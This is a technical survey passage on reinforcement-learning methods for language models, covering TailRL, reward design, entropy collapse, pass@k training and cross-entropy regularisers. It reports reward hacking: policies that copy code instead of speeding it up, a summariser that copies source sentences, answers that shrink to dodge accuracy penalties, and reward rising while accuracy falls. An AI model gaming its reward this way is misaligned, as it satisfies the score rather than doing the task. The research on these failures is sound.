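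The difference grows when good responses are rare. Suppose 15 of 16 rollouts score 0.5 and one scores 0.9. The best rollout's advantage is +0.38 with mean-centring, +3.87 with GRPO and +6.0 with TailRL. If it scored only 0.504, GRPO would still give it +3.87, but TailRL would give it +0.06. TailRL therefore gives a rare high score a large advantage only when it is well above the others.

Ramasubramanian and colleagues tested the method on four tasks, all with fresh rollouts for each update:

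- *Object boxes.* TailRL with 16 rollouts per image beat GRPO and RLOO with 1,024. An exact version of the objective, which was possible because the researchers could enumerate every box, matched or beat supervised training on the correct coordinates.
- *Mazes.* The reward gave partial credit for getting close to the goal and reached 1 only for a shortest path. The starting models found a shortest path between 0.01% and about 1% of the time. From the weakest ones, GRPO and RLOO did not learn reliably, while TailRL did. From stronger ones, the differences were small.
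- *Clicking on a screen.* With Qwen2.5-VL models, TailRL and RLOO were about equally accurate on the first attempt. But TailRL needed only 8 attempts with the 3-billion-parameter model, and 4 with the 7-billion-parameter model, to match RLOO's success rate with 1,024.
- *Faster code.* Qwen3-1.7B rewrote slow C++ programs. The reward was the speedup if the new program passed every test and 0 otherwise.

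The code task shows most clearly how training for average reward can fail. Before training, 74.4% of rewrites were incorrect, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. Copying the input earns a safe reward of 1, and GRPO and RLOO learned to do this. Over 98% of their programs were correct, and their mean reward settled just below 1. TailRL's programs failed more often, but its mean reward reached 2.92. With 1,024 attempts per program, its best rewrites averaged a speedup of 7.7 times, while those of GRPO and RLOO were no faster than the original. GRPO and RLOO did worse even on mean reward, which RLOO directly maximises, because they settled on copying before they had seen enough fast programs to learn from.

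All the methods in the maze experiment had the same continuous reward, but GRPO and RLOO still failed from weak starting points, so partial credit does not by itself solve the problem of rare success.

In all four tasks, a program computed the reward exactly, but some of the highest values of a learned style or quality score are mistakes. In the group of 16 above, TailRL pushes the top response up 16 times as strongly as mean-centring does, whether or not its score is correct. The choice of scale still matters too. Ramasubramanian and colleagues prove that giving some thresholds more weight is equivalent to stretching the reward scale at those points. A classifier's probability and a rescaled version of its log-odds would therefore lead TailRL to different policies.

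### How a continuous score gets gamed

A learned score reflects both quality and error. Suppose the two are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. Then, on average, half of the amount by which a score exceeds the mean is due to error. Training makes high-scoring responses more common, so it reinforces the error along with the quality. It can also move the policy towards text unlike the scoring model's training data, where the errors may be larger. A continuous score can keep rising, whereas a binary reward offers no further gain once a response passes.

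Ziegler and colleagues measured a case of this when they trained GPT-2 to summarise text using 60,000 human comparisons of summaries. Labelers preferred the model's summaries to human-written reference summaries 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. The model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which made up 71% of its sentences for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labelers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and the researchers suspect that some of them checked for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. Taking the first three sentences of the source did slightly better than the trained model.

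The copying was partly useful, because copied sentences are usually true. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and judged 26 accurate in one dataset and 29 in the other, compared with 8 and 19 for a model with ordinary supervised training. But the labelers' preferences no longer measured how well the model could summarise.

Rubrics can fail in a similar way. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) trained two models with GRPO to write long factual answers. Rewarding only the share of rubric points covered raised coverage sharply, but factual accuracy collapsed. Rewarding only factual accuracy raised accuracy quickly, but coverage stayed at or below its starting level. In early runs with the accuracy reward, one model's answers shrank within a few steps, because saying less is the safest way to avoid unsupported claims. Rewards that combined coverage and accuracy avoided both problems,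 though they improved accuracy more slowly.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, mentions a run whose reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek's developers did not use a neural reward model for the reasoning training of DeepSeek-R1 because they had found that large-scale reinforcement learning could exploit such a model.

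### Limits, gates and mixed rewards

One remedy is to limit the reward for very high scores. Passing a reward-model score through a sigmoid turns a rise from 0 to 3 into a gain of 0.45, and a rise from 5 to 8 into a gain of only 0.006, so raising an already high score adds little reward. The sigmoid needs to be centred near the scores that the policy currently gets. Otherwise it can give nearly all of them almost the same reward, as it would with Hwang and Kim's helpfulness scores.

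GRPO's normalisation can undo the effect of bounding the reward. If four responses score 5, 6, 7 and 8, a sigmoid maps them all to between 0.993 and 1. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which widens the gaps again and gives advantages of −1.64, +0.05, +0.68 and +0.91. A bounded reward works as intended only if the method subtracts the mean without dividing, or divides by a scale computed across many prompts.

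A second remedy is a *gate*, a binary check that a response must pass before the continuous score counts. The code-speed reward had a gate for correctness, and *Keep it Simple* multiplied its scores by pass/fail checks on length and on invented names. In *From Refuse to Richness*, a response that lacked the end-of-reasoning marker or had a very short answer got a fixed penalty and was not sent to the judge. Verma recommends adding a correctness gate once a policy starts to exploit a reward with several components. A gate prevents the policy from trading correctness for style, but the policy can still exploit the style score among responses that pass. A gate also produces ties, because every failure gets the same reward.

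Adding the two parts instead lets the style score break ties. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, plus 0.1 times a style score between 0 and 1. A correct answer then always gets a higher reward than a wrong one, and style affects the ranking only between answers that are both correct or both wrong. In HERO (2025), a similar hybrid, the verifier's result sets the range for a response's reward, and a reward model's score sets its position within that range.

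Under GRPO, the small coefficient on the style score limits its influence less than it seems to. When every answer in a group is correct, all of the variation in reward comes from style, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the coefficient. With a success rate of 0.9 and groups of eight, every answer is correct on 43% of prompts. As the policy gets better at a task, training therefore shifts towards the style score, which is easier to exploit than correctness.

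RLCR (2025) adds a continuous term that is harder to exploit. A binary reward pays as much for a lucky guess as for a confident correct answer, so the model has no reason to report its uncertainty. RLCR has the model state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 with its answer and subtracts the squared error of that confidence. With $c = 1$ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2.$$

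If the answer is correct with probability $p$ and the model states confidence $q$, the expected reward is $2pq - q^2$, which is highest when $q = p$. A model that is right 30% of the time gets an average reward of 0.09 if it states a confidence of 0.3 and −0.27 if it states 0.9. When $q = p$, the expected reward is $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so the model also gains by being right more often. A program computes the calibration term from a checkable outcome, so the model can't raise its reward by exploiting the errors of a second model that grades it.

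Rubrics are now common for tasks without a checkable outcome. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, though the documentation is often partial. A rubric divides a vague judgment into narrower ones, which makes it easier to see what the policy is exploiting. However, the coverage experiment shows that the policy can still exploit a rubric that omits something important, such as factual accuracy.

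DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), does not support Asadulaev and colleagues' passing claim that DeepSeek-V4 used scalar continuous rewards to achieve better results. The report describes rule-based checks and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, the developers replaced conventional scalar reward models with rubrics and a *generative reward model*, which writes out an evaluation of the response instead of only producing a number. The policy itself writes these evaluations, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge responses as well as write them.

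GRPO still needs a number for each response, so the written evaluation must end in a score, but the report does not specify whether that score is binary, graded or continuous. It credits the approach with strong performance from few human annotations but does not compare it with a scalar reward model. DeepSeek-V4 therefore shows a leading developer moving away from the kind of reward model that Ziegler and colleagues used, but provides little evidence on whether a continuous reward works better than a binary one.

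## Exploration and the loss of variety

SCST, RLOO, GRPO and PPO explore only by sampling from the policy, so they almost never reinforce responses that the policy is very unlikely to produce. Training also makes high-scoring responses more common and the rest less common, so samples gradually become more alike and exploration narrows.

### Waiting for a first success

If each rollout succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ rollouts is $1-(1-p)^n$. The table shows how large $n$ has to be.

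| Success rate | Rollouts for a 50% chance | Rollouts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 693 | 2,995 |
| 0.000001 | about 693,000 | about 3 million |

On a prompt with a success rate of 0.001, the first success takes 1,000 rollouts on average. With a binary reward and groups of 16, that is about 63 groups, and the first 62 provide no update. The wait may be shorter because all prompts share one network, so progress on easier prompts can raise the success rate on this one.

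A continuous reward can guide the policy before its first success. Suppose a task has ten steps and the policy gets each one right half the time, independently. Only about 0.1% of rollouts get all ten right, so a binary reward provides almost no signal. But if the reward is the share of correct steps, scores vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.16, and nearly every group contains better and worse responses. Once training has raised accuracy on each step to 80%, 11% of rollouts are complete solutions, which is enough for a binary reward to work too.

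Partial credit can also lead the policy to a local optimum, where every small change lowers the score although a better solution exists elsewhere. If a shortcut scores 0.7, and a sounder method scores 0.4 until the policy has mastered it, training favours the shortcut. This happened in the experiments on TailRL, where policies trained with GRPO and RLOO learned to copy programs instead of speeding them up.

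### The dispute over translation

Researchers argued about this limit in machine translation before they applied reinforcement learning to reasoning. *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen, Fox and colleagues, 2019) simulated the choice of a single token from a vocabulary of 30,715, starting from a real translation model's probabilities. The reward was 2 for the best token, 1 for the ten tokens that were most likely at the start, and 0 for all others. Within 100,000 steps, REINFORCE made the best token the most probable one only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth place, its probability hardly moved even after a million steps. The entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, fell from 3 to about 0.001.

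They then trained a German-to-English translation model with BLEU as the reward, and its score on test sentences rose from 30.31 to 30.73. With a reward of 1 for every translation, it rose to 30.72. A constant reward has an average gradient of zero, for the same reason that a baseline adds no bias. Individual updates still raise the probability of whichever token was sampled, usually a likely one, and in the simulations these updates made the distribution more peaked far more often than they made it flatter. Choshen and colleagues called this the *peakiness effect* and suspected that it accounted for much of the improvement credited to reinforcement learning.

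Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, replied that the earlier work had paid too little attention to baselines and exploration. They also distinguished further training on the kind of text the model had already been trained on from adaptation to a new kind. The table shows test BLEU. The *temperature* divides the logits before sampling, so values above 1 make unlikely tokens more common and values below 1 make them rarer.

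| Training | Familiar text | New kind of text |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward, no baseline | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward, temperature 1.2 | 34.15 | 21.58 |
| BLEU reward, temperature 0.8 | 34.26 | 23.82 |
| BLEU reward, running-average baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Same baseline, temperature 0.95 | 34.51 | 24.86 |
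| Minimum risk training, five samples | 34.68 | 27.08 |

Minimum risk training is a relative of REINFORCE that compares several samples for the same sentence. The choice of reward clearly mattered on new text, but on familiar text the model had little left to learn, so informative and constant rewards gave similar results, as they had in 2019. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found that training moved some correct tokens up from the lowest ranks, especially at higher temperatures.

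These runs show that the reward matters, but much of the concern about rare tokens remains. Peakiness increased in all of them, and supervised training on reference translations scored 29.38 on the new text, well above any of them. The results also fit the 2019 finding that the method works best when the model is already nearly right. A strong pretrained model meets that condition far more often than the translation systems of that time did.

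A third response was to reduce the number of tokens the policy can choose from, because a vocabulary of 32,000 to 50,000 tokens, far more actions than most reinforcement learning algorithms were designed for, was thought to make training unstable. In *NLPO*, the method from *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022), a periodically updated copy of the policy determines which tokens are plausible at each position, and the software sets the probability of all others to zero before sampling. This mask keeps the policy from wasting rollouts on nonsense, but it also rules out good tokens to which the copy assigns low probability. NLPO therefore restricts exploration to stabilize training, whereas most later methods try to widen it.

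### Entropy collapse

For a token position with prefix $s$, the entropy is

$$\mathcal{H}(s) = -\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid s)\log \pi_\theta(v \mid s),$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Two equally likely tokens give 0.69, and a 99% to 1% split gives 0.06. Researchers usually track the average over all positions in a batch. In their first runs with PPO and GRPO, the developers of *DAPO* saw this average fall quickly, until the responses in some groups were nearly identical.

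Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found the same pattern in 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained on mathematics and code with binary rewards. In runs of 2,400 gradient steps, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200. They fitted accuracy on validation problems, $R$, as a function of entropy:

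$$R = -a\,e^{\mathcal{H}} + b.$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data. With invented values of $a = 20$ and $b = 60$, accuracy is 23.6% at an entropy of 0.6, 33.0% at 0.3 and 37.9% at 0.1. Accuracy cannot exceed $b - a = 40\%$, because entropy cannot fall below zero. Cui and colleagues used only the first 36 training steps to predict the final accuracy of Qwen2.5 models, with an average error of 0.5 points on mathematics and 1.9 on code. GRPO, RLOO and a third method, PRIME, all followed the same curve, so the choice of advantage estimate did not appear to change the relationship between entropy and accuracy.

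A good fit does not show that low entropy causes the plateau. Accuracy and entropy both change steadily during training, and a curve with two constants can fit their relationship even if something else causes both to change. Cui and colleagues note that studies using other models or off-policy data have found different patterns. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites work in which deliberately lowering entropy improved performance.

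The reason entropy falls is better established. For a policy with one logit per response and a small step size $\eta$, Cui and colleagues show that one update changes entropy by approximately

$$\Delta\mathcal{H} \approx -\eta\,\operatorname{Cov}_{y\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(y),\ \pi(y)A(y)\big).$$

Entropy falls when likely responses have high advantages. In the "7 × 8" example, the most likely response, "It's 54.", is wrong, so the formula gives a rise in entropy of $0.020\,\eta$. If the answer key marked the two "54" responses correct instead, entropy would fall by the same amount. A competent model's most likely responses are usually good, so entropy usually falls. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed positive throughout training and was larger on easy prompts.

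### Attempts to keep entropy up

Raising the sampling temperature during training is the simplest remedy for lost variety, but it did not help when researchers tested it with continuous rewards. Kiegeland and Kreutzer got higher BLEU scores on new text with lower temperatures, and Razin and colleagues found that higher temperatures reduced the reward in their question-answering runs. A higher temperature makes every unlikely token more common, and most of these tokens are mistakes.

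An *entropy bonus* adds $\alpha\mathcal{H}$ to the objective, which pushes the policy towards more even probabilities everywhere. In binary-reward training on mathematics, Cui and colleagues found that coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect and that 0.01 made entropy explode. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy stable but did not improve accuracy over the other settings. A bonus did improve GRPO in Tajwar and colleagues' maze and GSM8K runs, which also used binary rewards, but it lowered the reward in Razin and colleagues' runs.

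*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) uses entropy more selectively. It adds a limited entropy term to each token's advantage and blocks the gradient through that term, so the update gives more credit to tokens chosen at uncertain points without directly pushing entropy up. Words such as "because" and "however" often occur at these points.

To preserve variety, DAPO raises PPO's upper clip limit. The usual range of 0.8 to 1.2 limits the relative change in a token's probability, so rare tokens have much less room to rise in absolute terms. When the advantage is positive, a token with a probability of 0.01 stops being pushed up once it reaches 0.012. For a token at 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, so its probability can keep rising towards 1. In DAPO's experiments, the tokens that reached the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2.

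They raised the upper limit to 1.28 and left the lower one at 0.8. If a token's probability started at 0.01 and rose by the maximum allowed with every batch of rollouts, it would pass 0.5 after 16 batches, instead of 22 under the old limit. Loosening the lower limit as well would have let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens down to almost zero. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports that the two limits have opposite effects on entropy.

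Raising the clip limit increased entropy but accounted for only 2 of the 20 points that DAPO's changes added on AIME 2024. That ablation used only correct-or-incorrect rewards. DAPO as a whole also did well on Hwang and Kim's continuous writing scores, but Hwang and Kim did not test the clip limit separately. Clipping can't be the only cause of entropy collapse, because entropy also fell in Cui and colleagues' GRPO runs without clipping.

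Cui and colleagues instead targeted the few tokens that contribute most to the covariance. For each token, they subtracted the batch averages from its log-probability and its advantage, then multiplied the two differences. In the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the product averaged 0.003 over all tokens but 5.65 over the top 0.02%. *Clip-Cov* removes a random selection of high-covariance tokens from the update, about two in every 10,000 tokens in the batch. *KL-Cov* keeps high-covariance tokens but penalises changes in their probabilities since the rollouts were sampled. The averages below cover seven mathematics benchmarks.

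| Method | AIME 2024, 7B (%) | Average, 7B (%) | AIME 2024, 32B (%) | Average, 32B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.2 | 38.6 | 21.8 | 45.8 |
| Higher upper clip limit | 18.1 | 38.8 | 35.6 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 22.1 | 40.4 | 32.3 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 22.6 | 40.6 | 36.8 | 52.2 |

These reported averages differ from a plain mean of the seven scores by up to 1.3 points, enough to reverse the order of Clip-Cov and KL-Cov at 7B. The improvement over GRPO at 32B is much larger than this discrepancy.

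A later comparison, *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), is less favourable. It tested several entropy-control methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and found no stable ranking. Clip-Cov had the best average over five benchmarks at 3B, and KL-Cov had the best at 7B. Low entropy did not always lead to poor accuracy, since a method called GTPO drove entropy close to zero early on, yet its 7B model still solved 71.0% of MATH500 problems with greedy decoding.

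Clip-Cov did not guarantee stability either. In the 7B run, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000, as responses grew to the length limit and stopped giving a final answer. By then almost every group contained only failures, so there was little signal to help the model recover. Verma also describes a Clip-Cov run that led early but later collapsed in response length, and concludes that the method slows some collapses but does not prevent them.

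Entropy collapse may cause problems besides reduced exploration. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models whose entropy had fallen further were worse calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy less closely.

### Does training find new solutions?

Training can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the number of problems it solves in at least some attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5%, and its pass@256 is practically 100%. If training raises one success rate to 90% and lowers the other to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@256 falls to 50%.

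Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across mathematics, code and visual reasoning. They compared models trained with binary rewards with the models they started from, including Qwen2.5 at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, allowing up to $k = 1{,}024$ attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems at $k = 1$, but the starting models overtook them as $k$ grew. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at $k = 128$. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

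Some correct answers could be lucky guesses, since a wrong argument can end in the right number. To check, the researchers read the solutions to the GSM8K problems that each model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. Falling entropy explained only part of the trained model's lower pass@k. When the researchers raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

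The result held for every algorithm they compared. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO, GRPO, RLOO, ReMax, DAPO and REINFORCE++, and measured how far each trained model's pass@1 fell short of the base model's pass@256. The gap ranged only from 42.6 points for RLOO to 43.9 for GRPO. The choice between a greedy baseline, which ReMax shares with SCST, and a group or learned baseline therefore made little difference here.

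ProRL (Liu and colleagues, 2025) argued that longer training can enable a model to solve problems that its base model fails even with extensive sampling. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), ProRL's gains of this kind were on puzzles built from letters in a two-dimensional grid, where the base model did poorly. *RL Grokking Recipe* also reports that, on one family of programming puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 fully solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each, but solved all of them after reinforcement learning in stages.

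Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, built a task in which they could check every step. A small transformer had to reduce a string of letters to one letter using fixed rules, and the harder strings needed more steps than its 256-token limit allowed. Training with GRPO and a binary reward for the final letter taught it to merge steps. For example, given the rules "ae becomes c" and "bc becomes a", it learned to turn "bae" directly into "a". The pretrained model had solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 attempts each, but after training it solved such problems reliably within 16. When the task was simplifying logic circuits, training also let Qwen3-4B find solutions within 16 attempts that had been rare in 1,024 attempts before training.

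Such results don't show that the solutions were impossible before training. A problem with a success rate of 0.001 has a 36% chance of producing no success in 1,024 attempts. But training still made a practical difference, and the training data helps explain it. 60% of Abdulsalam and colleagues' training problems had ordinary solutions that fitted the limit, so the policy could earn rewards before it discovered any shortcuts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that training on sub-tasks the model can already solve lets it assemble longer solutions. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that without such steps, the problems that most need new reasoning provide no reward to learn from.

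On ordinary mathematics and science problems, recent evidence mostly supports Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, using greedy decoding, got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 samples.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to the reasoning models they started from. At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in pass@1 came from finishing more or fewer answers within the limit. Problems that only the trained model solved in eight attempts, minus those that only the starting model solved, added at most 2.1 points on any of four test sets. One of the 20 was a later version of ProRL's model. Its whole gain on physics, at its training limit of 8,000 tokens,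 came from finishing more answers. These findings don't refute the puzzle results, which concern different tasks, and eight attempts are too few to show that a model can't solve a problem.

The two sides may also be measuring different parts of the same process. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on the MATH training set. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but a larger number stopped being solvable. Between the fifth and twentieth epochs, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping early would have avoided most of that loss.

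### Training for pass@k

If pass@k is what matters, a method can maximise it directly. With a binary reward, its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\text{pass@}k = k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla_\theta p.$$

The factor in front of $\nabla_\theta p$ is the weight on each prompt:

| Objective | $p = 0.001$ | $p = 0.01$ | $p = 0.05$ | $p = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| pass@8 | 7.9 | 7.5 | 5.6 | 0.06 |
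| pass@256 | 198 | 20 | 0.0005 | 0 |

When $k$ is large, pass@k training gives almost no weight to prompts that the policy already solves occasionally. On any single prompt, the gradient still points in the same direction as for pass@1. Pass@k training therefore shifts weight between prompts without adding any incentive for new kinds of response. This can preserve variety by reducing further training on prompts the policy already solves. MaxRL shifts the weight more gradually by combining the gradients for every $k$.

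To estimate the gradient from $n$ rollouts, of which $m$ are correct, one can average over all the ways to pick $k$ of them and give each subset a reward of 1 if it contains a success. A correct response then has an advantage over a wrong one only in subsets where the other $k-1$ responses all fail. The difference between their weights is proportional to the share of such subsets,

$$\binom{n-1-m}{k-1}\bigg/\binom{n-1}{k-1}.$$

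For pass@8 with 16 rollouts, this share is 0.53 with one success, 0.05 with four and zero with nine or more.

Chen and colleagues tested an extreme version, updating only on groups of eight rollouts that had all failed, with a reward of −1 for each. Because the method doesn't subtract the group's mean, these groups still produce an update, and making wrong answers less likely makes right ones more likely on average. The expected update is $(1-p)^{7}\,\nabla_\theta p$, which is one eighth of the pass@8 gradient. If the policy has no chance of solving a prompt, the expected update is zero and the actual updates are pure noise. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on two harder benchmarks.

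The full method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), estimates each prompt's weight from how many of its rollouts succeed. With eight rollouts and a target of pass@16, the weight is 6.0 for no successes, 2.1 for one, 0.7 for two, 0.2 for three, and zero for four or more. BBG also gives positive rewards less weight than negative ones. The table shows pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Method | MATH-500, pass@1 (%) | MATH-500, pass@256 (%) | AIME 2025, pass@1 (%) | AIME 2025, pass@256 (%) |
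|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5 | 96.2 | 7.4 | 53.3 |
| REINFORCE | 75.5 | 92.0 | 10.4 | 50.0 |
| GRPO | 77.5 | 93.0 | 10.8 | 46.7 |
| BBG | 75.6 | 96.6 | 9.9 | 63.3 |

BBG kept most of the improvement at pass@1 and avoided the loss at pass@256, though its lead over the base model on AIME is only three questions out of 30. On OlympiadBench, BBG scored 37.1% at pass@1 and 78.5% at pass@256, compared with 38.2% and 74.6% for a baseline with the same reduced weight on positive rewards but no gating. Gating therefore lowered pass@1 by about one point and raised pass@256 by about four.

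Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how people use the model. Extra variety is valuable when a test suite or proof checker can pick out the one correct attempt, but much less so when a user sees only one answer. These pass@k experiments all used binary rewards. For continuous rewards, the counterpart of pass@k is the expected highest score among $k$ responses, which TailRL builds on.

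## Cross-entropy losses and KL penalties as regularisers

Training a policy only to raise a score can make it write broken sentences, lose skills that the score does not measure, or settle on a single answer. Cross-entropy losses and KL penalties limit these problems in different ways.

### Cross-entropy before reinforcement learning

The oldest and most common use of cross-entropy is to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. After this training, Ranzato and colleagues' language models had a perplexity of about 50, roughly equivalent to choosing among 50 plausible words at each step. With random parameters, their perplexity would have been close to the vocabulary size of about 10,000.

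The model with the lowest cross-entropy is not necessarily the best starting point for reinforcement learning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT by first fine-tuning the pretrained model GPT-3 on human-written demonstrations for 16 epochs, or passes over the data. Cross-entropy on held-out text rose after the first epoch, a sign of overfitting, but further epochs still improved the model's reward-model scores and human ratings.

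MIXER, Ranzato and colleagues' method, moved gradually from one kind of training to the other. Its loss for one sentence was

$$L = -\sum_{t \le s} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}) \;-\; (r-b)\sum_{t > s} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where the first $s$ words come from the reference text and the policy samples the rest. For translation, the researchers trained with cross-entropy alone for 25 epochs, on sentences of up to 25 words. They then lowered $s$ by three words every five epochs until REINFORCE covered the whole sentence, which takes about 40 more epochs. Combining the two losses without this schedule was not enough to get training going from random parameters.

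*Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (2016) reports that MIXER was very sensitive to the form of its schedule and to the learning rate. Most later methods start from a well-trained model and apply reinforcement learning to the whole response at once.

### Cross-entropy as an added loss

Developers can also keep a cross-entropy term throughout reinforcement learning:

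$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \gamma\, L_{\text{CE}}, \qquad L_{\text{CE}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The versions differ mainly in the text $\mathcal{D}$ and the weight $\gamma$.

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) added a cross-entropy loss on reference translations, with a weight of 0.017, to the reinforcement learning loss to stabilise training. The reward was a sentence-level variant of BLEU, and the baseline was the mean reward of 15 samples. Starting from a fully trained model, this second stage raised BLEU for English to French from 38.95 to 39.92 but left English to German almost unchanged (24.67 before and 24.60 after). Human ratings of the French translations did not improve. They averaged 4.46 before this stage and 4.44 after, on a scale from 0 to 6, so the developers left reinforcement learning out of their experiments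 on Google's production data. These results do not isolate the effect of the cross-entropy loss, because the second stage used both losses.

*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) provides a cleaner test. The researchers trained a news summariser with SCST, using the overlap measure ROUGE-L as the reward, and compared it with a mixture of the two losses:

$$L = 0.9984\,L_{\text{RL}} + 0.0016\,L_{\text{CE}}.$$

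People then rated summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10, with five raters for each summary.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| SCST | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

SCST alone had the highest ROUGE scores and by far the least readable summaries, which often ended in fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." Adding a cross-entropy loss reduced the ROUGE gain but produced the best human ratings.

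The cross-entropy weight is small but not negligible, because the two losses are on different scales. SCST multiplies each log-probability by a difference in reward. If that difference is 0.05, the reinforcement learning weight is about 0.05 and the cross-entropy weight is 0.0016, or about 3% as large. Cross-entropy also pushes towards fluent text at every step, whereas the SCST updates vary in sign and partly cancel. *Neural Abstractive Text Summarization with Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Shi, Keneshloo and colleagues, 2020) lists a later summariser that also included a reinforcement learning loss in its objective.

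InstructGPT's developers had a different problem. PPO made the model better at following instructions but worse at several standard language tests, a loss they called an *alignment tax*. Their remedy, *PPO-ptx*, takes $\mathcal{D}$ from the pretraining data, so the policy keeps practising ordinary next-word prediction. The full objective to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big],$$

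where $z$ is a piece of pretraining text and the term with $\beta$ is a KL penalty. PPO-ptx reduced the losses on all the tests, and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the model surpassed GPT-3. It still trailed GPT-3 on translation and on the reading tests DROP and SQuADv2. Human preference for its responses hardly changed.

The coefficient on the pretraining loss needs tuning. According to the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), a coefficient that was too large interfered with learning from the reward model, and one that was too small did little to reduce the alignment tax. The method also needed far more pretraining data than PPO data, and developers who start from someone else's model may not have that data. *Safe RLHF* (2023) used supervised fine-tuning examples for this reason. This preserves the behaviour in those examples, but they cover a much narrower range of text than pretraining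 data.

### Correct samples and demonstrations

VAPO, the critic-based method for long reasoning, adds cross-entropy on the policy's own correct responses:

$$L = L_{\text{PPO}} - \frac{\mu}{N}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{C}} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of correct responses in the batch, $N$ is the number of tokens in them and $\mu$ is a weight. In VAPO's ablation, removing this term lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 by 6 points.

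The term is a cross-entropy loss, but it does not tie the policy to outside text. Its gradient is that of REINFORCE with a binary reward and no baseline, except for the division by $N$. It therefore makes a correct response more likely even when the critic predicted success with certainty and the advantage is zero. This makes more use of rare successes, but it could also make the policy's responses lose variety faster.

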